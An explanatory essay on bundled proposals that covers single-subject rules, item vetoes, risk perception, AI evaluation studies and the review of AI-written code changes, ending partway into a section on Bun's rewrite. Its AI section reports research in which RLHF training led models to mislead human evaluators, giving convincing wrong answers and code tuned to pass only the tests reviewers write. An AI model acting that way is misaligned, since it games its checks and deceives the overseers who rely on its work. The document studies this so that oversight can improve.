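Most American state constitutions require each bill to deal with only one subject. Many states apply the same rule to citizen initiatives, in which members of the public draft a law, collect signatures and put it to a statewide vote. Voters can't amend an initiative, so whoever drafts it has full control over its contents.

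A perfectly enforced rule would have protected the voters in both of Câmara and Eguia's examples. Half of an unpopular policy is as likely to fail as the whole if it can't be combined with another policy. But the rule would also have stopped voters 1 and 2 from making a trade that benefited the group.

*Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* (Marshfield, 2026) argues that the delegates who adopted the rule never meant it to stop every such trade. Marshfield read the debates of 63 state constitutional conventions, beginning in 1837. Legislatures at that time spent much of their energy passing laws for particular people and places, such as divorces, company charters and payments to individual towns. By one estimate, these made up about 90% of the laws that Indiana passed in 1849 and 1850. Legislators traded votes to get such favours, and delegates adopted the rule partly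 to stop this. They also wanted to make laws easier to find at a time when nobody had catalogued them properly.

States began applying the rule to initiatives in 1912, assuming that voters needed the same limits as legislators. Since about 2000, courts have enforced it more strictly against initiatives that combine policies to attract different groups of voters. Marshfield thinks courts should be strict about private and local favours but lenient about general policy.

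The rule can catch a risky part that voters would probably miss. In 2022 the highest court in Massachusetts blocked an initiative that would have classified drivers for companies such as Uber as independent contractors. The court found that vaguely worded provisions also seemed to limit the companies' liability to people the drivers injured. A voter with a firm opinion about drivers' employment status could easily have missed the liability provisions.

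#### What counts as one subject

*The Single-Subject Rule* (2019), by the law professor Richard Briffault, finds that neither courts nor scholars have agreed on a clear definition of a single subject. Education and taxes could be two subjects, or both could be part of one called "paying for schools". Judges can define the subject narrowly to strike down a law they dislike, or broadly to uphold one they like. CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a single-subject rule* (2024) quotes Briffault as calling the rule "a good idea in principle" but hard to put into practice.

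Courts can differ widely on whether a bill covers too many subjects. In 2023 North Dakota's Supreme Court struck down a large budget bill for this reason, and legislators had to return for a special session to pass its contents again in separate bills. In 2024 Nebraska's Supreme Court upheld a law that combined a 12-week limit on abortion with restrictions on gender-related medical treatment for minors. Both parts concerned medical care, but someone could easily support one and oppose the other.

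Courts must also decide what to do with the rest of a bill that breaks the rule. Oklahoma's Supreme Court struck down a broad law on civil lawsuits even though the law contained a severance clause, according to the Federalist Society's *Citing Rule Against Log-Rolling, Oklahoma Supreme Court Overturns Comprehensive State Tort Reform*. The useful provisions were lost with the rest, as they are when a court refuses to sever an unfair contract term. The dissenting judges warned that other comprehensive laws could be struck down in the same way.

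Marshfield suggests that courts could instead divide an initiative into separate ballot questions, much as American companies must give shareholders separate votes. Voters would not lose the useful part, and the court would not have to guess which part they wanted. But the court would still need to decide where to divide the initiative, and voters might undo a genuine trade by approving only one side of it.

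#### How judges apply the rule

*Judges' Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases* (Matsusaka and Hasen, 2011) examined 765 votes by judges in 154 cases about initiatives between 1997 and 2006. Matsusaka and Hasen classified judges as Democrats or Republicans, often by the party of the governor who appointed them, and initiatives as liberal, conservative or neither. They treated a judge as agreeing with an initiative when a Democrat ruled on a liberal measure or a Republican ruled on a conservative one.

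| How strictly courts enforced the rule | Upheld when the judge agreed | Upheld when the judge disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Leniently (California, Washington) | 88.3% | 80.6% |
| Strictly (Colorado, Florida, Oregon) | 83.2% | 41.1% |

Strict courts upheld the initiatives they agreed with almost as often as lenient courts did, but upheld the others much less often. This is hard to explain if judges were only counting the subjects in each initiative.

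However, politics may not explain the whole gap. About 70% of the judges were Democrats and 57% of the initiatives were conservative, so many of the disagreements must have involved Democratic judges and conservative measures. If conservative measures in the strict states covered more subjects, judges of any party should have rejected more of them. Matsusaka and Hasen found the same pattern after controlling for each initiative's length and other factors, but length is only a rough guide to the number of subjects.

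Gilbert's *Does Law Matter?* used surveys to measure the number of subjects more directly. Judges were 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the ballot measure with the highest subject count than in the one with the lowest. So the number of subjects does affect their decisions, as the rule requires. Their politics also affected their votes, especially when a measure was politically prominent or the law was unclear.

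The two studies are compatible. The 78-point difference is between the extremes, where most people would probably agree on the answer. Most of the disputed initiatives will fall in between, where a strict rule gives judges more opportunities to act on their own views.

#### Can voters judge a package themselves?

Marshfield argues that voters need less protection than courts suppose. In a competitive campaign, voters can learn a lot about an initiative from who supports and opposes it, without reading all of it. Marshfield cites research that found voters are good at telling whether a compound initiative would improve on the current law.

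That is a good answer to the worry that voters are confused, but a proposer can exploit even voters who judge every package perfectly, if all they can do is compare it with the current law. The governor in the first example correctly judged that the package was no worse than doing nothing, and still lost the whole benefit of the good policy.

Nobody has a monopoly on proposing initiatives, so if one group packages a popular policy with an unpopular one, another can collect signatures for the popular policy alone. Doing so takes money and time, and the rival measure may not reach the same ballot. But the possibility of a rival gives initiative drafters a reason, which legislative leaders lack, to leave out unpopular additions.

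### The item veto

An *item veto* lets a president or governor strike individual items from a spending bill and sign the rest. Governors in 44 states have this power. Unlike a single-subject rule, it doesn't require anyone to define a subject, and it lets the reviewer decide where to cut.

Congress gave the president a similar power in the Line Item Veto Act of 1996. Within five days of signing a bill, the president could cancel particular amounts of spending, new benefit spending or tax breaks that helped only a few taxpayers. The Act also covered amounts listed separately only in committee reports, to keep Congress from protecting projects by combining them into larger sums in the bill. To restore an item, Congress had to pass another bill, which the president could veto, so a project that had first passed with a simple majority might need two-thirds of both chambers to survive.

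President Bill Clinton cancelled 82 items in 1997. Congress restored 38 of them, all military construction projects, by overriding his veto the following February. Those projects were worth $287m, in a year when the federal government spent about $1.65 trillion.

The US Supreme Court struck down the Act in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998). The case concerned two cancelled provisions. One would have let New York keep disputed federal money for Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. The other would have given a tax break to owners who sold food-processing businesses to farmers' cooperatives.

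The court held, by six votes to three, that the Constitution lets a president sign a bill or return it to Congress, but not sign it and then remove parts. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Clinton had in effect amended two laws "by repealing a portion of each". Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, saw little difference between cancelling an item and declining to spend money when Congress had made the spending optional, as presidents had long done.

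Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the majority and added that the Act let a president reward one group and punish another. A president could, for example, offer to spare a senator's project in return for a vote on something unrelated, using the threat of splitting one package to create another. The court did not decide whether item vetoes are good policy, and the ruling does not affect governors' item vetoes, which come from state constitutions.

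#### What happened in the states

In a 1988 study of state budgets from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, Douglas Holtz-Eakin tested whether states spend less when governors can use an item veto to remove wasteful projects. On average, the item veto made no clear difference to budgets in the long run. It seemed to matter only under certain political conditions, such as when the governor's opponents controlled the legislature.

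The average is hard to interpret. Few states gained or lost the item veto in those years, so researchers mostly have to compare states that may differ in other ways. Legislators who expect a veto may leave an item out, in which case the veto works without the governor using it. They may also add extra spending for the governor to cut, so a governor can use the veto often and save nothing.

Total spending is also a poor test of whether governors removed the right items. A governor might strike out a useless road and spend the money on a good school, which would improve the budget without making it smaller. But governors don't seem to use the veto mainly to remove waste. James Gosling studied more than 500 item vetoes issued in Wisconsin from 1975 to 1985 and concluded in 1986 that governors had used them more for policy and partisan advantage than to control spending.

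Wisconsin's governors have an unusually strong item veto because they can strike out parts of sentences as well as whole items. Some deleted individual letters to make new words, until voters banned this in 1990. Others joined pieces of separate sentences to make new ones, until voters banned that too in 2008.

In 2023 Wisconsin's legislature passed a budget that let school districts raise an extra $325 per student in each of two school years, ending with 2024–25. Governor Tony Evers struck out some words, two digits and a hyphen, so that the increases would continue until 2425. The state's Supreme Court upheld the change in 2025 by four votes to three. To undo the additional 400 years of increases, the legislature would have to pass a new law, which a governor can veto.

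## Experiments on how well people and models judge proposals

An item veto lets a governor reject parts of a bill, and separate votes let shareholders reject parts of a proposal, but both first have to know which parts are bad. Psychologists have tested whether people can judge a risk without letting the benefits sway them, and AI researchers have tested how well people and models judge AI output.

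### Does a visible benefit make a risk look smaller?

In the water utility example, bundling changed how much risk the utility would accept, but not the engineers' estimate of that risk. If the savings also made the remote-control link look safer, the utility would accept even more danger than calculated.

Surveys have repeatedly found that the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they think it is. They rate vaccines and X-rays as very useful and fairly safe, and cigarettes as the reverse. In reality, if risk and benefit are related at all, riskier things should tend to be more beneficial, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

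In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked a technology rated its benefits high and its risks low, and people who disliked it did the opposite. One possible explanation was that people were weighing the benefits against the risks and reporting the balance on both scales. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tried to rule out that explanation in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They suspected that people were instead using an *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which an overall good or bad feeling determines both ratings.

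People should rely more on a mental shortcut when they have little time to think. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and air travel. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the others had as long as they liked. The researchers calculated the correlation between the risk and benefit ratings of each item. A correlation of −1 would mean that higher benefit ratings always went with lower risk ratings, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average correlation was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the limit and 0.07 without it.

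This was a small study, and the result depends on how it is measured. Correlations within each student's own ratings averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that could more easily be due to chance. The students without time pressure also answered quickly, taking about 5.5 seconds per rating, only a second more than the others.

A second experiment is closer to reviewing a package. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales, read a paragraph about each, and rated them again. Each student read only one kind of paragraph: high benefit, low benefit, high risk or low risk. For example, the low-risk paragraph on nuclear power described its safety record and left out its advantages. Students who read it lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, but also raised their average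 benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

Not everyone responded this way. The paragraphs changed the target rating as intended only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the researchers had predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Each paragraph gave information about either risk or benefit, and the table shows how much people's rating of the other changed.

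| Paragraph | Rating it left out | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |

Reading about benefits made the technologies seem safer by a little over half a point, but reading that the benefits were small did not make the technologies seem riskier. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous.

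Neither team showed that feelings cause the effect. Participants may have read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". If so, asking reviewers to estimate the chance of a specific accident, instead of rating risk in general, might remove much of the problem.

The participants were students and online volunteers who had no documents to check and nothing to lose by being wrong. An engineer with failure records may be harder to sway, but these experiments didn't test that. The benefit and the risk also belonged to the same technology, whereas in the water utility's package most of the savings come from the pump schedule and the danger comes from the link. No participant rated the risk of one thing after reading about the benefits of another, so spillover between the parts of a package is plausible but untested here.

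### Convincing answers that are wrong

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train AI models, people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people rate convincing mistakes highly, this training could make the model's mistakes more convincing.

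Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The researchers gave 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The other model wrote short programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

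The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs. It covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Score from a reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Score from a reward model built on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
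| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators also approved more outputs overall, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more accurate. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the extra approvals weren't due to carelessness.

In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing simple tests. After training, the model's faulty programs could pass every test evaluators wrote, while the untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first. For one problem, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests but fooled its evaluators. The untrained model's program passed 58% but often failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model's code was also harder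 to read, so evaluators had to rely more on testing.

On the story questions, the trained model was better at inventing believable evidence and less likely to contradict itself. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a method that reads a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model.

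#### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the story experiment. The training code cut each story to about a tenth of the average story length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

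They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

The correction is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three training setups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. When they kept the newer model but removed the full stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in the original setup. The choice of model may therefore explain part of the original result.

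The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The reanalysis, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, says it would be somewhat surprising if this explained most of the effect.

In the same article, the original researchers reply that many companies can't afford to train models on long texts. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. Their paper had not explained this and had presented the training as standard practice.

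The reanalysis doesn't change the finding that the evaluators approved more wrong answers, but it undermines the claim that ordinary training would have the same effect. Training improved accuracy only when the reward model could compare an answer with the story. The original experiment is therefore a better guide to the hard-to-verify parts of a proposal, where the reviewer also lacks the information needed to tell a correct answer from a convincing one.

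### Choosing between research proposals

Research proposals have no answer key, unlike questions about a story. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can at least predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

The experiment began with 93 proposals that people had written for an Anthropic research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have led to those proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in response to a final set of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them assessed each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

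At first, two researchers comparing the same proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments that the researchers were strongly confident about.

To get clearer preferences, they kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels, though that estimate mostly combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

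Of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the labels 60% of the time, and the worst agreed 41% of the time. A model that guessed on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 tries. Fable 5 was therefore only just distinguishable from guessing, and all the other models scored within that range. Fable 5's result is also less certain than this comparison suggests, because the pairs aren't fully independent and one proposal can appear in as many as ten of them.

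Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions (Baig and colleagues). Its overall score was 60%, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. This seemed to drive 42% of the models' predictions when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. When the researchers hid the question, the models' agreement on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The sample is small, but the error is easy to understand, because it is much easier for a model to check whether a proposal answers a question than whether the research would work.

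Fable 5 did improve with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. Irrelevant changes also affected models' judgments. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points.

#### What agreement with experts measures

The labels in TASTE record what one researcher preferred. Nobody carried out the projects to see which was more useful, so a model that judged better than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

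Suppose that every researcher picks the better proposal with probability *a*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 77% then implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would also score only 87%, because 13% of the labels would be wrong. The initial agreement of 53% implies that a researcher working alone was right about 62% of the time.

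Those figures are too optimistic if researchers make the same mistakes. For example, two people who both overrate a fashionable technique will agree about it and both be wrong. Researchers who agree 77% of the time may be right 87% of the time or much less often, and more agreement data can't show which.

Another approach is to judge work by what happened afterwards. *TastyBench*, for example, ranks research by how quickly it gathers citations, so it needs no expert scores. But citations measure influence, and researchers may cite a dangerous method as often as a safe one.

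The TASTE researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about 10 minutes per proposal. A LessWrong commenter on the *TASTE* post doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion, and thought the models also had too few resources.

More importantly for packages, TASTE measures which proposal researchers prefer overall. It doesn't test whether anyone would notice a harmful step planted in an otherwise good proposal, so a model could score well and still miss such a step.

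### Scoring part by part

A reviewer could try to avoid these errors by scoring each part of a proposal before judging the whole. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommend this in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Their method, the "mediating assessments protocol", has three main rules:

- Decide in advance which questions matter to the decision.
- Assess each question separately, using evidence and ignoring the answers to the others.
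- Leave the overall judgment until all the assessments are finished.

The method borrows from research on job interviews, which predict performance better when interviewers score a fixed list of qualities separately than when they chat with candidates and form a general impression. It also addresses the effect Finucane and colleagues found. A water utility could ask one engineer to estimate the chance that the link fails without saying how much it saves. Using separate readers is a stronger safeguard than asking one reader for separate scores, because people who see the savings first may be unable to ignore them.

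Scoring each part separately doesn't always help. In 1998 Glenn Regehr and colleagues compared checklists of individual actions with broader ratings of candidates' performance in practical medical examinations. Experts' broad ratings were more reliable than the checklists, and adding a checklist did not improve them. A candidate can get full marks on a checklist for performing every step, despite poor judgment about when to perform them.

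TASTE offers indirect evidence about research proposals. Its researchers scored each proposal's general idea and practical approach before scoring it overall, but the labels use only the overall scores, so the test doesn't show whether combining the separate scores would have produced more agreement. Based on the researchers' discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to one person not knowing about earlier research. Examining each part more carefully might prevent many of these disagreements.

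But in 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work. In another 21%, they disagreed about how important, achievable or original the project was, or about how much each quality should count. Separate scores would show where such people disagree but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

The five models that Baig and colleagues compared in detail did somewhat better with a written scoring guide, with average agreement with the labels rising from about 47% to 55%. Much of the gain came from Fable 5, which rose from 46% to 60%. Scoring proposals one at a time did not help Fable 5, which reached 58% compared with 60% when it saw them side by side. Neither result directly tests scoring a proposal part by part, because the model still gave each proposal a single overall judgment.

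AI graders can do better when people have broken a task into specific requirements. PaperBench, which OpenAI researchers published in 2025, tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. It divides the work into 8,316 requirements that a grader can check individually, and each paper's authors helped write the requirements for their paper. The best AI grader scored 0.83 out of 1 when compared with human graders, on a measure that penalizes both passing bad work and failing good work.

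This is much easier than judging a new proposal, because the papers' authors already knew what a successful result looked like. A list of requirements also won't cover any danger its writers didn't foresee.

Adding up scores can recreate the problem with bundled proposals, because points for the benefits can offset a failure on a risky part. Suppose a water utility gives ten points for each of ten requirements and accepts any proposal that scores at least 80. A proposal that fails only the requirement for safe remote control gets 90 points and passes. To prevent this, the utility would have to reject any proposal that fails that requirement, whatever its total score.

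### Is checking easier than producing?

People's ability to oversee AI systems that outperform them at a task depends partly on how much easier it is to check work than to do it. In *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that checking is easier in most fields. A shopper can compare two smartphones without being able to build either, and a scientist can review a paper in far less time than it took to write. If this is also true of AI safety research, people could let AI systems produce it and reward the best work.

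Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, also defended this view in 2022, pointing to ordinary research and development. He argued that people in most fields can recognise a good idea that they would not have thought of themselves, and that they can make progress without judging every idea correctly.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, replied that people often overlook the flaws in things they buy. One of his examples was the single-hose portable air conditioner. It blows indoor air out of the house, which draws warm air in from outside and undoes some of the cooling. Customers feel cold air from the machine and give it good reviews. Christiano thought Wentworth overstated the loss, but even if he was right, the reviews were not a good way to measure it. Similarly, the doctors who prescribed Panalba couldn't tell from their patients' recoveries what novobiocin added.

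Wentworth also argued, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation in General* (2022), that checking a solution can be harder than producing one, so the usual comparison with puzzles is misleading. A completed sudoku is easier to check than to solve because the rules specify exactly what to look for. But a programmer can easily write a program that is certain to stop, such as one that prints a single word, while Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Checking is harder in this case because the checker has to handle any program, whereas the programmer can choose a design that is simple to reason about.

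The experiments partly support both sides. Evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues could test a program in ten minutes, which probably took less skill than writing it. But they became much worse at judging programs after training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests. Leike's comparison with shopping is therefore less reassuring if the producer has learned which features shoppers check.

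Joe Carlsmith's *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) discusses empirical and conceptual research separately. People can often check empirical work by repeating an experiment or testing its predictions, as they do in other sciences. Conceptual work, such as an argument that a future system would be safe, is harder to check because researchers may have no experiment that would settle it and may disagree about what makes an argument good. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can first do much of the empirical work, including research on how to evaluate other AI systems, and that this will make the conceptual work easier to trust, though he doesn't regard success as guaranteed.

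TASTE falls between these two types. Its proposals are for empirical research, but the researchers had to judge them before anyone had run the experiments. Their initial agreement of 53% shows how hard that is, although it doesn't show that writing a better proposal would have been easier. Running a small pilot of each project would have produced evidence to settle some of their disagreements.

The water utility can test the pump schedule in its package without knowing how to design one, but building the remote-control link would be far easier than showing that it almost never fails.

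## Large code changes: reviewing AI-written software piece by piece

Software teams decide on bundled proposals every day. A programmer who wants to alter a shared program submits a *code change*, a set of lines to add, delete or rewrite, with a short description. In a *review*, another person reads the change, comments on it and decides whether to add it to the program. GitHub, a popular site for sharing code, calls the submission a *pull request* and calls accepting it *merging*.

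A change is *tangled* if it mixes edits that serve different purposes. A programmer fixing a bug may also add a feature and tidy some nearby code, then submit all three together. A reviewer who wants the fix must accept the rest too or send everything back.

Code should be easier to split than a law or a pill, because the reviewer can ask for the pieces separately with little effort and run the program after adding each one to see what happens.

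### How common tangled changes are

Herzig and Zeller, in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), examined more than 7,000 changes from five open-source projects. Each change was linked to a resolved bug report or other request. Depending on the project, between 7% and 20% of the bug fixes were tangled, meaning they combined separate tasks. Nearly three-quarters of the tangled changes combined just two tasks.

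Those percentages are minimums. Herzig and Zeller classified a change only when they had no doubt, and as outsiders to the projects they couldn't decide in about 86% of cases. Of the changes they did classify, 57% were tangled. That figure is probably too high, because a phrase like "some formatting and cleanup" in a description shows that a change is tangled, while developers rarely write that a change does only one thing.

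They also wrote a program to split tangled changes. To test it, they combined changes that programmers had made separately and checked whether it could separate them. It put about 80% of the edits in the right group when the combined change covered two tasks, but only 58% when it covered four. No program can always get this right, for the same reason that Turing's halting problem has no general solution.

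Herzig and Zeller worried that tangled fixes mislead researchers who count bugs, because they make files unrelated to the bug look faulty. They thought tangling caused programmers no trouble and didn't want projects to forbid it. If a function's misleading name caused a bug, renaming the function is a sensible part of the fix.

### Does splitting help reviewers find defects?

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this with 28 professional developers and graduate students. The reviewers first practised on a small arcade game of about 3,000 lines. They then reviewed a change of around 100 lines that gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and also reorganised some existing code. The researchers had planted three defects in it. Half the reviewers received everything as one submission, and the other half received the new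 behaviour and the reorganisation separately.

| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 13 min 51 s | 12 min 39 s |

Splitting the change made no measurable difference to the number of defects found, how long the review took or how well reviewers understood its purpose. The difference in suggested improvements could also be due to chance. Only one of the 28 reviewers found the third defect.

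The one statistically significant benefit was the drop in false alarms. Screen recordings showed that reviewers with separate changes looked at more of the surrounding code, which di Biase and colleagues think made them more accurate. One reviewer of the combined change wrongly complained that only one part of the program used a certain function. But there were only seven false alarms, so a few careless comments could have produced much of the difference.

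With 14 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on defects. Its results are consistent with reviewers of split changes finding anywhere from about 0.8 fewer to 0.4 more of the three defects, on average. In an earlier study, Tao and Kim (2015) found that students answered questions about a change more accurately when they saw it in separate parts, and took about the same time.

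Splitting a change is still worth asking for, since it takes the author little effort and reduces false alarms, which waste everyone's time. But reviewers shouldn't assume that splitting will make a hidden defect easy to see.

### Splitting harder programs

A 100-line change that takes 15 minutes to review may be too easy for splitting to matter much. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used a harder task. The study took 30 competition problems for which GPT-4 had written a program that failed. Thirty programmers, including 11 experts, six of them olympiad medallists, then spent a total of 177 hours trying to repair the programs.

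The programmers sometimes received the program as GPT-4 had written it, and sometimes a version that an AI system had divided into short functions, each with a description of what it does. The divided version behaved the same way on the test cases, so it contained the same mistakes.

Non-experts fully repaired 30% of the original programs and 63% of the divided ones. For experts, the figures were 57% and 90%. Non-experts also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to get their programs to pass 68% of the tests. Dividing the program made little difference on problems that non-experts could repair within 25 minutes, which fits the result from di Biase and colleagues.

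How the AI system divided the program mattered too. Mechanically giving every loop and condition its own function helped less than a method based on people's experience of making repairs. When people compared two versions of a program without trying to repair them, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4 picked it 78% of the time after seeing a few examples.

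The programmers' task was to debug programs that didn't work, whereas a reviewer usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Wen and colleagues also didn't test subtle errors that people tend to overlook, so their results provide little evidence about programs built to look right, like those in their later experiment on misleading output. Dividing a program this way lets people assess its functions separately, but they can't accept some and refuse the others, because all the functions belong to one solution.

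In *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting code changes also helps AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They collected 453 agent-written changes that caused previously passing tests to fail. Two other AI models tried to fix the failures, with and without a version of the change split by purpose into an ordered series of pieces. The split version raised one model's success rate from 26.9% to 31.3% and the other's from 30.8% to 36.0%.

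Some of that gain probably came from telling the repairers which piece broke the test. Jiang and colleagues made sure that the program could run after every piece, so they could search for the faulty one. The search tests the version halfway through the series, discards the half that can't contain the fault, and repeats, so 16 pieces need only four tests. Two other splitting methods, which did not always leave a program that ran after each piece, produced gains about a third as large.

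A large code change can only be split into pieces that each leave the program working. In one example, a program looks up its default storage system in a list. One edit replaces the list's only entry, "local", with "sqlite", and another changes the default from "local" to "sqlite". With either edit alone, the program looks for an entry that isn't there and crashes. The two edits have to stay together, but a third edit, to the program's logging, can be separate.

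The repairers also relied on the description attached to each piece. In one attempt, an agent kept doubting a correct repair because it conflicted with a misleading description. A reviewer who reads the descriptions instead of the code could make the same mistake.

### What AI agents submit

Much of the research on agents' submissions uses AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. Most researchers analyse a smaller set of 33,596 from better-known projects. According to the breakdown in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), OpenAI's Codex wrote about 65% of these and Claude Code just over 1%, so averages mostly describe Codex. The Copilot submissions in one heavily filtered subset come from only 11 weeks, beginning in May 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then.

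Acceptance rates for AI agents' submissions vary widely. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that projects accepted 83% of Codex's submissions on average but 45% of GitHub Copilot's. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) puts Copilot at 68%, counting only closed submissions that someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on. Readers therefore can't learn much from an acceptance rate unless they know how the study chose its submissions. Projects also accept documentation more readily than changes to what a program does, so an agent that mostly writes documentation will look better.

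*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues in which larger changes were less likely to be accepted, whichever agent wrote them. Large changes may be accepted less often because they attempt harder tasks, so this doesn't prove that reviewers reject what they can't read.

Whether agents write larger changes than people depends on what researchers measure. On a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, agents' changes are twice as large as people's, according to research that Jiang and colleagues cite. But *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that AI-assisted changes in real projects were smaller than comparable human ones and needed more modification later. That study covered only code that projects had kept, so developers may already have trimmed or rejected the largest changes.

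The evidence on defects is mixed as well. Among rejected agent submissions that reviewers commented on, the most common problem is code that doesn't do its job. But most rejected submissions have no comments on particular lines, so the reasons are often unknown. Projects also accepted people's Claude Code submissions less often than the ones they wrote themselves. However, in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), AI-written utility programs failed less often than the standard human-written versions.

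Human code review was unreliable before AI agents began writing code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in approved changes.

AI systems now do some of the reviewing. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 AI-written submissions that an AI system had also reviewed. In 84% of them, at least one reviewer was the same product that wrote the code, so it may miss the same problems. The first AI review typically arrived within five minutes. Such reviews still cover a minority of submissions overall, but in projects that have adopted agents, automated review has overtaken human review, according to research cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026).

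Many people who use AI-written code don't read it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analysed about 500 descriptions of how scientists check such code. In 53% they ran it to see whether it worked, in 19% they read it, and in 3% they used a set of tests.

### Bun: a million lines at once

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Users download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, uses it inside Claude Code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner and a pre-release Claude model translated Bun from the programming language Zig into another, Rust, in 11 days in May 2026. The Zig version often crashed or wasted memory because its code released memory too early, twice or never. Rust automatically rejects many such mistakes before a program can run.

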